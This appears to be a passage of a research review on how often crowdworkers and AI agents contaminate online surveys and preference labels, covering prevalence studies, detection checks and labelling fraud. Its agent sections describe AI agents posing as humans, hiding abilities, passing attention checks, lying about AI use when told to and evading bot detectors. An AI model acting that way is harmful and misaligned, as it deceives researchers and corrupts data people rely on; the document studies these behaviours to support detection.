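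The reported rate of AI use depends heavily on what the question counts as use. In June 2026, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, asked 1,201 German residents on Prolific about their work there. 6% said they used AI to generate answers or pick multiple-choice options, 21% said they used it only for small corrections to their language, and 73% said they didn't use it at all. Counting both groups of users gives 27%, which is not far from 34%.

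Workers may also lie about using AI. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using it, including the five whose pasting looked suspicious. A list experiment is meant to make honesty safer, because nobody has to admit to the sensitive behavior directly. One group reads three harmless statements and reports only how many are true. Another group does the same with those three plus the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.20 true statements and the second 1.34, the sensitive statement is true of about 14% of people.

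In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. They used both a direct question and a list experiment to estimate how many had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. Asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference could easily be chance. Fear of admitting AI use therefore doesn't seem to hide much of it, although the list experiment has a wide margin of error (10–19%) and can't correct for people who have forgotten.

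### Where "up to 45%" comes from

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, by Raluca Rilla and her colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports chatbot-made answers in up to 45% of submissions on Prolific, one of the highest figures in circulation for the platform. A box in the paper explains that the figure comes from a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The researchers say that some of the answers were obviously a chatbot's, but they don't say how many, or how many people took part in the pilot. They state that the case is an illustration and not a new empirical finding.

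Copying and pasting has innocent uses, such as looking up a word or drafting an answer in another program. In the first Prolific summarising study, the detector flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text. If that rate also held where 45% of participants copied or pasted, about 25% would have used AI. That estimate may be too high, because people are unusually tempted to hand summarising to AI. For their main study, Rilla and her colleagues blocked pasting but recorded attempts, and only 4.7% of participants tried, a drop they don't explain. They also found identical nonsensical answers from a few people who had passed every check, so the 4.7% figure misses some cases.

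Others stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. A 2026 comment in *Nature* repeated "up to 45%". *Will AI ruin the social sciences* (2026), a June feature in the same journal, treated copying or pasting in one pilot as an estimate of how many answers to such surveys are now pasted from a language model. Xu and Malkin describe the same figure as an upper bound that can't confirm any AI use, which is the better reading.

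### Matching chat histories to submissions

Sehgal and colleagues also looked at what workers had typed into ChatGPT. An earlier, unrelated study had collected the ChatGPT histories of 767 Prolific workers in the US, the UK and Canada, all of whom used ChatGPT at least once a week. In July and August 2026 the team invited them to upload their Prolific task records, which give the start and finish time of every task. Of those invited, 425 did so, and 408 had usable records, which covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

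The team first found 12,564 submissions during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. Many of these messages had nothing to do with the task. The team then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the response the worker was supposed to give. Explaining an instruction didn't count, nor did polishing an answer the worker had already written. This left 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total, with a margin of error from 0.72% to 1.32%.

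The lead author checked the model's judgments on 100 of the overlapping submissions and agreed with 88. The model may have misjudged some submissions, but such errors could not bring the rate close to 30%. Even if ChatGPT had supplied answers in all 12,564 overlapping submissions, the rate would be 1.76%.

Most assistance was brief. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the task. The share of individual answers that came from ChatGPT must therefore be lower than 1%. Workers who used ChatGPT more in daily life were more likely to use it on a study, and assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks.

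Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% included help with what Sehgal and colleagues call a bounded response, meaning a choice, a rating or an exact answer such as a number. A preference label is a bounded response. In 55.1%, ChatGPT supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation. (The percentages overlap because one submission can contain several kinds of help.) The prediction that chatbots would spread to multiple-choice questions was therefore correct, though only about 0.5% of all submissions in this sample included help with a bounded response. Prolific's detector for AI assistance checks only open-ended questions.

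Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. Among the assisted submissions with a payment decision, the team found 60 where the study's visible instructions forbade AI. Researchers had paid for all 60. A low rejection rate is therefore no evidence that workers produced a batch of labels without AI.

The team found no detectable rise in assistance over more than three years. However, the team counted a submission only if it fell between a worker's first and last ChatGPT messages, so even the early data come entirely from people who had already started using ChatGPT. If ChatGPT users kept asking for help at the same rate while more workers became users, assistance across Prolific would have risen, but this study would not have detected it.

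### How 68% of workers and 1% of submissions can both be true

Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. This is compatible with a rate of 1% of submissions, because workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each and a single assisted one was enough to count a worker in the 68.4%.

If a worker uses ChatGPT on each submission with probability $p$, and makes $n$ submissions, the chance of at least one assisted submission is

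$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A worker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using ChatGPT on any given submission has an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions. The share of workers who have ever used AI will therefore keep growing as they gain experience, even if nobody's habits change.

ChatGPT use was very uneven across workers. About 279 workers had at least one assisted submission. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the sample, accounted for 64.1% of all assisted submissions, or about 4,550. The other 258 or so had about 2,550, which is roughly ten each out of well over a thousand submissions. Excluding the heaviest 21 lowered the overall rate from 1.00% to 0.40%, so those 21 must have made about 80,000 submissions, and even they used ChatGPT on only about one in eighteen.

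The 68% is also the less reliable of the two figures, because one misjudged exchange is enough to wrongly count a worker as an AI user. The same mistake would barely change a total of 7,100.

### Who donates, and what the histories miss

People who cheat often may be reluctant to share the evidence. The study's design reduces this problem, because workers donated their chat histories months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, and the request for those records did not mention the earlier donation. Among the 767 people whose chat histories the team already had, those who uploaded their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't.

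That comparison covers only the second step. In the earlier study, 2,884 people qualified, but only 767 finished it and donated a history. The other 2,117 left no history, so nobody can compare them with the donors. If they used ChatGPT on 3% of their submissions, three times the donors' rate of 1%, the rate for everyone who qualified would be about 2.5%, which is much higher than the donors' rate but still low.

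The lack of data on other chatbots is a larger gap. Of the 408 workers, 312 (76.5%) said they used another AI service more than once a month, but the team collected only ChatGPT histories. Those histories would not reveal a worker who used Claude for Prolific studies, kept a second ChatGPT account or deleted the relevant conversations. If these workers used other chatbots on their studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the true rate would be about 2%. For the rate to reach 8%, they would have to use the others seven times as often, which is hard to believe because they all used ChatGPT every week.

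Sampling weekly ChatGPT users, by contrast, pushes the estimate up. In a follow-up to the July survey, 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If the others never used AI and did the same amount of work, a rate of 1% among weekly users would mean about 0.6% across the platform. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether their figure is too high or too low overall. They also can't confirm that workers submitted what ChatGPT gave them.

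### Why the figures differ

| Source | Platform and date | Task | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, 2023 | Summarising | Summaries that a detector flagged | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Summarising | Summaries that a detector flagged | 33–35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific, 2024 or earlier | Open-ended questions | Workers who say they use AI | 34% |
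| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* | Prolific, 2025 or earlier | One page of a pilot | Participants who copied or pasted | 45% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Short survey | Participants who pasted suspiciously or admitted AI use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, 2025 | Short survey | Participants who pasted suspiciously or admitted AI use | 84% |
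| Romberg and colleagues | Prolific, 2026 | Any | Workers who say AI writes or picks answers | 6% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2026 | Any | Workers who say they have ever used AI | 11–14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Any | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever did so on a study | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Any | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1% |

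Task type probably explains most of the gap between a third and 1% on Prolific. Every worker on the summarising task had to produce text that a chatbot writes easily. The donated records cover everything the workers did, including studies that mostly involved clicking. They also include tasks that workers abandoned or were screened out of, which gave them little to ask a chatbot about.

Even Xu and Malkin's 8% may be compatible with 1%. With only 50 participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Their survey also had several open-ended questions. In the donated records, about 4,080 submissions included AI help with free-form answers. If only a tenth of all submissions had asked for any writing, close to 6% of those would have included such help. The one-tenth share is a guess, because Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many submissions asked for writing.

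Platform also matters, but estimates of its effect differ widely. In 2025, the same survey detected ten times as many people using chatbots on MTurk as on Prolific, whereas in 2023 the two platforms had similar levels of chatbot use on the summarising task. MTurk may have become worse since 2023, or nearly everyone may have been equally tempted to use a chatbot for that task. The 2025 MTurk figure may also include the organised fraud and random clicking that other audits found there. No study of donated histories covers MTurk, so these explanations remain untested.

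Workers' self-reports fit the observed behaviour least well. If 63% of Prolific's workers use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of those have used it on a study, then at least 43% of all workers should have done so, but only 11–14% say they have. The workers in the linked study may have been more experienced than average, and many people may have forgotten asking ChatGPT one question two years earlier, or may not think of it as help. None of this explains why a third of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported using AI in an earlier survey on the same platform. The two surveys are therefore not good evidence that AI use has fallen.

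For someone who buys preference labels on Prolific, 1% is a better starting point than 33% or 45%, because it covers a wide mix of tasks and half of the assistance involved bounded responses. But Sehgal and colleagues grouped evaluation and annotation with attitudes and personal questions, and they give no separate rate for comparing AI outputs. Labelling projects are also often longer and better paid than ordinary Prolific work, and both were associated with more assistance. They repeat the same task hundreds of times, so a rater who finds that a chatbot can do it has a reason to keep using it.

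Uneven chatbot use among raters matters more in a small workforce. If one rater in twenty is a heavy user, a random group of 40, about the size of OpenAI's team of raters for InstructGPT, has an 87% chance of including at least one. If the work is divided equally and that person hands every comparison to a chatbot, 2.5% of the labels will be the chatbot's. The effect of these labels on a reward model depends on more than their number, because a chatbot's errors tend to lean the same way.

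### What dataset builders report

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 58 did so to evaluate the outputs of AI models and 38 to train models, so many do work close to preference labelling.

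Forty-four of the hundred researchers had seen answers they took to be AI-written. The other 56 may have had clean data, or may not have noticed such answers. This figure also counts anyone who had ever seen one, so it doesn't measure how much of the data was affected. The share rises with experience, as it does among workers, and was 60% among researchers who had used crowdsourcing for more than five years.

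Most of the 44 researchers relied on impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned a writing style typical of AI, and the same number mentioned suspiciously fast work. Nine had workers who told them they had used it, and only five used detection software. Speed is one of the few signals they listed that a buyer of preference labels would have, but it is an uncertain guide. In the Prolific summarising experiment, workers who admitted using AI finished 22% sooner than the rest. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though that difference could be chance.

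Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem. Thirty-one had taken precautions, most often a warning or attention checks, and about a third of the 31 had disabled copying and pasting. Ten had expected it but done nothing, half of them because they didn't know what to do.

They also disagreed about what to do with the affected answers. Twenty-five researchers excluded them, others labelled them or analysed them separately, and six kept them with no special treatment. Seventeen, more than a third of those who noticed AI use, rejected submissions, while thirteen took no action against the workers. That share is hard to reconcile with the 99.6% approval rate in the donated records, unless most AI assistance on Prolific goes unnoticed or researchers there are unusually forgiving. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid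 it.

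## Tests with AI agents built to answer surveys

A worker who consults a chatbot still has to open the survey and submit the answers, but an AI agent can complete the whole survey without a person. Several researchers have had agents take surveys and checked whether the agents' answers could pass as human. These tests measure what agents can do when someone runs them, not how many are answering surveys on real platforms.

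### Westwood's agent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an agent with two parts. One reads each survey page and enters the answers, imitating a person's pace and movements. The other, a language model (mainly OpenAI's o4-mini), decides what to answer. Westwood gave the model a randomly drawn persona for each run, with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party. The model also kept a record of its earlier answers, so that a persona who reported three children would not later report none. One prompt of about 500 words covered every question.

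Westwood collected 43,800 answers to 139 questions. The agent's 99.8% pass rate covers only the 20 attention checks. Westwood gave each check to 300 personas, and the agent made 10 errors in those 6,000 attempts. In *This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls*, an article on the technology site TechSpot, Thubron wrongly applied the 99.8% rate to all of the more than 43,000 tests.

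To save time, Westwood collected most of the answers by running the language model alone, without the part of the agent that clicks and types on a survey website. He documented the full process working on Qualtrics, a widely used survey site, but the 99.8% measures only how often the model chose the right answers, not how often the agent would get past checks on the browser, the device or mouse movement.

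The agent usually hid abilities that would have given it away. When Westwood asked it to do things that few people can do, such as writing FORTRAN code or quoting the Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7% of the time. It was less convincing on state capitals, getting 74.8% right, which Westwood considers too many for a typical respondent. He didn't test a human comparison group, and he doesn't claim that the agent's answers match the spread of opinion among real people.

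An agent's answers may also be biased towards what the researcher seems to want. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike on another country. In an earlier study with human participants, support was 9 points higher when the target was not a democracy (50% against 41%). With the agent, the gap was 34 points (57% against 23%), and the model correctly identified the purpose of the study in at least 84% of runs. An agent that rates chatbot answers might similarly favour the one the developer seems to prefer. Hiring more raters averages out random clicking but can't remove a bias that all the agents share.

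Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, excluding the cost of obtaining accounts that a platform will accept. The typical payment was $1.50. Westwood also repeated some of the tests on eight other models. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and he describes his results as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do.

### How 10 to 52 answers could flip a poll

Westwood also took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. Depending on the poll, 10 to 52 would have changed the leader, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. He did not enter an agent into any of the polls.

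Each false response for the trailing candidate closes the gap by one. If a poll has $n$ respondents and the leader is ahead by a share $L$ of them, the number of false responses needed is

$$k > n \times L$$

In a poll of average size, adding 10 responses can overturn a lead of about 0.6 percentage points, and adding 52 can overturn one of about 3.2 points. Overturning a 10-point lead would take 160, or 9% of the enlarged sample. The numbers are small because the race was close. Using 52 dishonest people would have had the same effect as using 52 agents, but the agents would be cheaper and easier for one person to organise.

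Westwood acknowledges that the attacker would also need the polling company to invite the false accounts. Someone who controlled 1% of a panel's accounts could expect about 16 places in a sample of 1,600. Westwood thinks polls that recruit by random dialling or by postal address are probably immune.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer asks raters which of two models is better. If one model wins 51% of 1,600 comparisons, it leads by 32, and adding 33 false labels for the other model would reverse the result. The calculation doesn't apply to training a reward model, because that doesn't depend on a single tally.

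### Newer and cheaper agents

Westwood had to write his own software, but Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that by early 2026 anyone could download or subscribe to an agent that would complete a survey. They ran nine agents 40 times each on a survey about AI that 3,242 people on Prolific had already taken. Three of the agents ran on one powerful desktop computer and cost nothing beyond the hardware and electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The human participants had earned £0.75, or about a dollar, so only the most expensive agent would have cost more to run than the survey paid.

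Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. An invisible checkbox came closest, catching each agent at least once, but it caught one of them in only 3% of runs. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two agents on every run and three on none. Cloudflare, a service that detects automated traffic, flagged none. Writing was the best way to tell the agents from people. The free agents' writing was the furthest from human text, but their timing was closer to people's than the commercial agents' timing was. Buyers of preference labels receive the timing but no writing, so the free agents may be the hardest for them to notice. The article doesn't report how often the human participants failed the same checks.

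In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) used a mock survey that included something closer to a preference task. One page had four questions, each asking the respondent to select the correct one of two images. Three small, freely available models completed 600 runs in about three hours, or 18 seconds per run, and passed every attention check. They succeeded partly because the page's code described the options in a form they could read. A website owner can remove such descriptions from images, but a rater comparing two chatbot answers needs to see the text, which a language model can read just as easily.

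Some commercial agents refuse to answer surveys. Xu and Malkin tested browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, and Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times when the survey explicitly asked for authentic human answers. In spring 2026, Leib Litman of CloudResearch recorded another Claude product, Cowork, completing a survey as an invented person after a single prompt. CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics*, which describes the recording, doesn't mention whether that survey asked for human answers, so the two results may be compatible.

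Xu and Malkin also found that asking respondents which chatbot they had used caught agents surprisingly well, although the agents didn't report it consistently. Rilla and colleagues told their agents to identify as human, and only one of the nine regularly reported using AI. The question takes little effort to ask and is worth including, but it mostly catches agents whose owners haven't told them to lie.

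### The argument over prevalence

Rothschild and colleagues accept that an agent can complete a survey when given the link. They object that this is much easier than running an account on a managed platform for months without detection, which Westwood's paper didn't test. They also want both cases distinguished from a person using a chatbot for some of the answers.

The criticism is partly fair. Westwood says he does not contend that such agents "dominate online survey panels". But he suggests that AI fraud is already occurring, and his evidence has little to do with agents. He cites an industry estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, which he concedes is not specific to AI. He also cites the survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a chatbot to help answer open-ended questions.

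Rothschild and colleagues' claim that Westwood withholds his code is less well founded. According to his paper, he published the code that generates the answers and reproduces the analysis, and withheld only the scripts that enter answers into Qualtrics, to prevent misuse. But an outsider would need those scripts to test whether the agent gets past a website's technical defences.

They submitted their letter to *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, on 27 February 2026. The journal rejected it on 22 May, and they then posted it unchanged. The authors, two of whom have ties to Prolific, call for researchers to try running agents inside a real panel. Such a test would settle much of the dispute, but neither they nor Westwood reports having run one.

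Westwood does not appear to have answered this letter. He and Samuel Frederick had already replied in *PNAS* to a different group of critics, and the reply's title describes AI contamination of surveys as "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues object that the reply gives a rate of suspected chatbot use without first applying the known methods of reducing such use, so the rate is probably higher than a careful researcher would see. They add that the reply omits the questionnaire, the sampling plan and the analysis.

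The counts so far support the critics. The ten-platform audit found almost no agents outside MTurk, and CloudResearch says it reviewed 300 million surveys in a year without detecting agents that completed whole surveys. The companies behind both counts sell detection tools and could count only the agents their tools recognised.

### How often the checks flag real people

Prolific offers two "authenticity checks" that researchers can add to studies built in Qualtrics. One uses more than 15 signs, such as pasting and switching tabs, to look for people who write their answers with a chatbot. The other, the bot check from the ten-platform audit, works on any type of question. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared the bot check with six other methods on 125 people and 125 agent runs.

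| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | What it requires of the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% | Nothing extra |
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% | Extra questions |
| reCAPTCHA, with a strict threshold | 96% | 7% | Nothing extra |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | Nothing extra, but needs a mouse |
| Questions too hard for most people | 47% | 31% | Extra questions |
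| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | Extra questions |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% | Extra questions |

Gordon gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% for the check on written answers. All of these figures come from Prolific's own staff. The 125 people had the highest approval ratings on the platform, so the checks might wrongly flag more people in an ordinary sample.

When agents are rare, even a test with a low false-positive rate can flag more humans than agents. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 raters are agents. Mouse tracking would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 40 people, so four out of five flagged accounts would be human. The illusions would catch all ten and wrongly flag 287 people. A buyer who dismissed everyone flagged would probably lose some kinds of people more than others.

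Westwood's agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, while Gordon's five agents passed 68%. The gap is probably due more to one agent than to the checks, since Gordon writes that only Prolific's custom-built agent failed at a significant rate. Both results support Gordon's conclusion that attention checks are useful for finding distracted people but not agents.

The illusions are less reliable than their 100% result suggests. The single illusion question in Rilla and colleagues' survey caught their agents in 0% to 43% of runs. Gordon used three illusions and counted anyone who failed at least one as an agent. This catches more agents but also flags more people. If 11% of people failed each illusion independently, about 29% would fail at least one of the three.

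### A number that exists only in motion

Video offers another way to separate people from agents. The check in *Mission Possible* shows plain numbers one after another, so a program that captures enough still frames can read them. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025) describes a test that covers both the number and the background with random black and white dots, so any single frame looks like static. The dots on the number move differently from those on the background, so a person sees the number as soon as the video plays.

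Of 182 managers who took the test on Prolific, 181 typed the correct number, for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The test took them 10.7 seconds on average, including reading the instructions. In a supervised session, all 27 students who saw the test passed it.

Bleeker and Gotsch gave the video to two leading models of 2025, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro made up a wrong number every time. GPT-5-Thinking spent several minutes writing programs to compare the frames, then stopped without finding the number. Neither did better after the researchers explained how the test worked.

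The human results are more convincing than the machine ones, because ten failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%. Newer models may also do better. Bleeker and Gotsch concede that a specialised program might recover the number by comparing frames pixel by pixel. If someone wrote and shared such a program, other people's agents could use it. The researchers also recommend a warning beforehand because they haven't established whether the flickering pattern could trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

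### Looking for human mistakes

In *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, a comment in *Nature*, Panizza (2026) proposes looking for the limits of human reasoning, rather than the weaknesses of AI, to detect AI respondents. As models improve, there are fewer tasks they can't do, but people keep making the same kinds of mistakes, so a respondent who never makes any would look suspicious. The comment's abstract gives no false-positive rate.

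Some evidence supports this idea. Westwood's agent knew too many state capitals, and the chatbots that Gordon benchmarked for the ten-platform audit outperformed people on nearly every measure. But an agent can also hide its abilities. Westwood's declined to write FORTRAN, and its score on state capitals fell to 30% when its persona had not finished high school. Gordon's questions that were too hard for most people used a similar principle and did little better than chance.

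The method has a further drawback for preference labels because it treats good reasoning as a sign of AI. A developer may be paying for experts precisely because they reason better than most people, and the check would flag the best of them.

### The contest

Detection companies mostly test their own products, so an independent trial would be valuable. CloudResearch announced one in 2026, with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as judges. The judges mix 500 verified people with 500 agent runs in a live survey, and the detection tools have to tell them apart. Anyone can enter an agent, and the prize is $50,000. The judges are to publish the share of agents caught and the share of people wrongly flagged.

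CloudResearch promised the first results "within weeks". In July, *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026), a set of the company's conference slides, still listed the first round as current. No results appear to have come out by early October. CloudResearch claims that its own tool, which analyzes cursor movements, has caught every commercial agent with no false positives, but the company doesn't say how many people or agents it tested.

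With 500 people, the contest could give a much more precise estimate of false-positive rates than the existing tests. If a tool flagged none of them, its true rate would probably be below about 0.6%, compared with 2.4% for a tool that flagged none of 125. But the people come from CloudResearch's own panel, so its tool may do better on them than on people from elsewhere.

An unclaimed prize would not be enough to support the slides' conclusion that bots can be detected and that the panic was "overblown". According to Paris, an agent has to escape every detection tool in the contest to win, whereas a fraudster needs to escape only the one a platform uses. Someone with an undetectable agent might also prefer to keep it secret. At Westwood's profit of $1.45 per survey, about 34,500 surveys would earn as much as the prize.

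### Two texts and one click

Tools that examine writing can't check a preference label that comes without written text. These tools include Prolific's check on written answers and the detectors in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), which score the text of one answer or of all a respondent's answers together.

Prolific's bot check, reCAPTCHA and mouse tracking would still work in preference labelling, because they examine the session rather than the answer. Mouse tracking might even work better than it does in surveys. Gordon found that people made about 85 mouse movements per page and most agents only 6 to 10, but he warns that the right threshold depends on the survey. A labelling project shows each rater hundreds of nearly identical pages, so the buyer can work out how much movement is normal and judge each rater on all their pages together. Mouse tracking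 wouldn't help with raters who work on phones, and a designer can make an agent's movements more human, as Westwood's agent shows. Gordon doesn't report how well mouse tracking worked against the custom agent that Prolific built to avoid detection.

The moving-image test and the illusions would also work as extra questions between comparisons, but they confirm only that a person was present when the question appeared. A rater could pass at the start of a session and then leave an agent to label, so the buyer would have to repeat the test at unpredictable moments. If each comparison takes a minute, one 10.7-second test for every 20 comparisons would add less than 1% to the work. Someone running several agents could still answer each test by hand, but they would have to stay at the screen, which limits how many agents they could run.

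## Reports of fraud in commercial labelling and public voting

No outside researcher has published an audit of a contracted labelling workforce, so the evidence about these workers comes from leaked documents, undercover reporters and criminal courts. These sources can show that a fraud happened and how people organised it, but not how common fraud is, because reporters and prosecutors look for fraud and have no reason to count honest work.

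### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI is a San Francisco labelling company that hires contractors through two websites it owns, Remotasks and Outlier. In 2025, soon after Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion, the business magazine *Inc.* published an investigation of "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. The investigation drew partly on Scale's internal documents, and Landymore summarised it for the technology site Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

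According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" during 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The term covered gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. *Inc.* also found that supervisors had been told to run submissions through ZeroGPT (not GPTZero), a tool meant to detect chatbot text. Scale produced these records for its own use and had no reason to exaggerate the problem, so they are good evidence that contributors were submitting chatbot text.

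Other claims rest on the memories of former contractors. One, who had managed a review queue at Remotasks, said that nobody verified the degrees clients required and that Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. Former contractors also said that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by using a virtual private network to hide their location. These accounts are plausible, but the figure of 800 is hard to interpret without the total number of contributors.

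Scale told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both could be right, because Scale's reply is mainly about what Google received and the documents are mainly about what contributors submitted. If 30% of submissions were spam and reviewers caught 90% of it, about 4% of what the customer received would be spam. If reviewers caught only half, about 18% would be. Scale's statement doesn't include a catch rate. Landymore's suggestion that the spam might explain errors in Google's AI search summaries is speculation.

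TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* covers a separate Business Insider report that outsiders could open Scale documents, including spreadsheets that marked some contractors as "cheating". Scale responded by disabling public sharing. The spreadsheets suggest that Scale was looking for cheats, but they don't show how many it missed.

It isn't clear whether the spam included preference labels. Landymore doesn't describe the tasks, and the phrase "thought processes" suggests written reasoning rather than clicks. But the same websites also supply rating work. Nieman Lab reports that Outlier's workers grade the accuracy and grammar of AI outputs, and that developers often use the results for RLHF. Nearly all the workers interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* had written prompts or evaluated outputs. If Bulba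 Experts did include preference labels, ZeroGPT couldn't have checked them, and reviewers would probably have caught a smaller share of the spam.

### Accounts for sale and rent

Some people do labelling work through accounts that belong to someone else. Two reporters for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and other sites. Their article, *Scams and Shadow Workers*, is undated, but they held AlgorithmWatch fellowships in 2024–2025.

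People trade Outlier accounts because pay depends on the country where an account is registered. Someone in Kenya or India can earn much more through a Spanish or Canadian account than through a local one. Some people buy an account outright. Others work on an account whose owner lives in a richer country and split the pay with the owner. The worker connects through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in the owner's country.

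In one test, a reporter posed as a resident of Spain and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work, but he was recruiting, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

The reporter also tried to buy an account. A seller offered one for $70 and claimed that it paid $35 an hour. After receiving the $70, the seller asked for another $30, received it, and then demanded $50 more without handing over the account. Some advertised accounts may therefore not exist, so counting advertisements could overestimate the number of traded accounts in use.

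In the last test, a reporter posed as an account owner and offered workers 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One said a Canadian owner already gave him 50%, and another sent images of his work on an Italian account. A third, who claimed to manage a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work themselves. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. Verification at sign-up doesn't prevent rentals, because the account owner is a real person with real documents. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier's monitoring catches some of the trade. The reporters never watched anyone complete a task on a rented account, so the evidence that this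 happens comes from the workers' own claims and images.

In a more recent case from Nigeria, Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, describes freelancers who had evaded Outlier's location rules for months. Then TikTok creators posted guides to the method, many new accounts appeared, and Outlier froze thousands of accounts and demanded government identification. This is a short opinion piece that blames influencers, so "thousands" is a rough figure. If the sequence is right, Outlier noticed the newcomers but had missed the people already evading its rules, so the number of frozen accounts is a better measure of enforcement than of fraud.

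These reports resemble what Leib Litman of CloudResearch found on MTurk, where many supposed bots were people abroad who misstated their location. CloudResearch has a commercial interest in that finding, but AlgorithmWatch and Ukoh have none and describe similar behaviour on a labelling platform. Excluding whole countries may increase the trade. Remotasks closed its Kenyan business in March 2024, and AlgorithmWatch suggests that this may be why so many of the people it met were Kenyan, since they had the experience but no longer had a legitimate way to use it.

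A label from a rented account is still a human judgment unless the worker uses a chatbot, and the worker may be skilled. But the buyer no longer knows which country the label comes from, which would spoil a dataset meant to compare preferences across countries. A worker who gives up half the pay also has more reason to hurry, for example by using a chatbot.

One person with several accounts causes a different problem, because buyers often ask several raters to judge the same pair of answers and take the majority's choice. If three raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time and work independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and all three agree on about 44% of pairs. If one such rater controls all three accounts and repeats the same choice, the majority is right only 75% of the time, but the accounts agree on every pair. A buyer who treats agreement as a sign of quality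 would prefer the fraudulent group.

### Op4G and Slice

A US criminal case shows how much fake data a company can sell without using bots. Op4G ("Opinions for Good") was a New Hampshire market research firm whose opt-in panel members shared their payments with charities. In April 2025, prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging eight people with conspiracy to commit wire fraud by selling fabricated survey data through Op4G and a newer firm, Slice (*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire). Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive and one of the defendants, later accepted a detailed account of the scheme in his *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, 2025). That account is stronger evidence than the indictment because he accepted it, although it has not been tested at trial.

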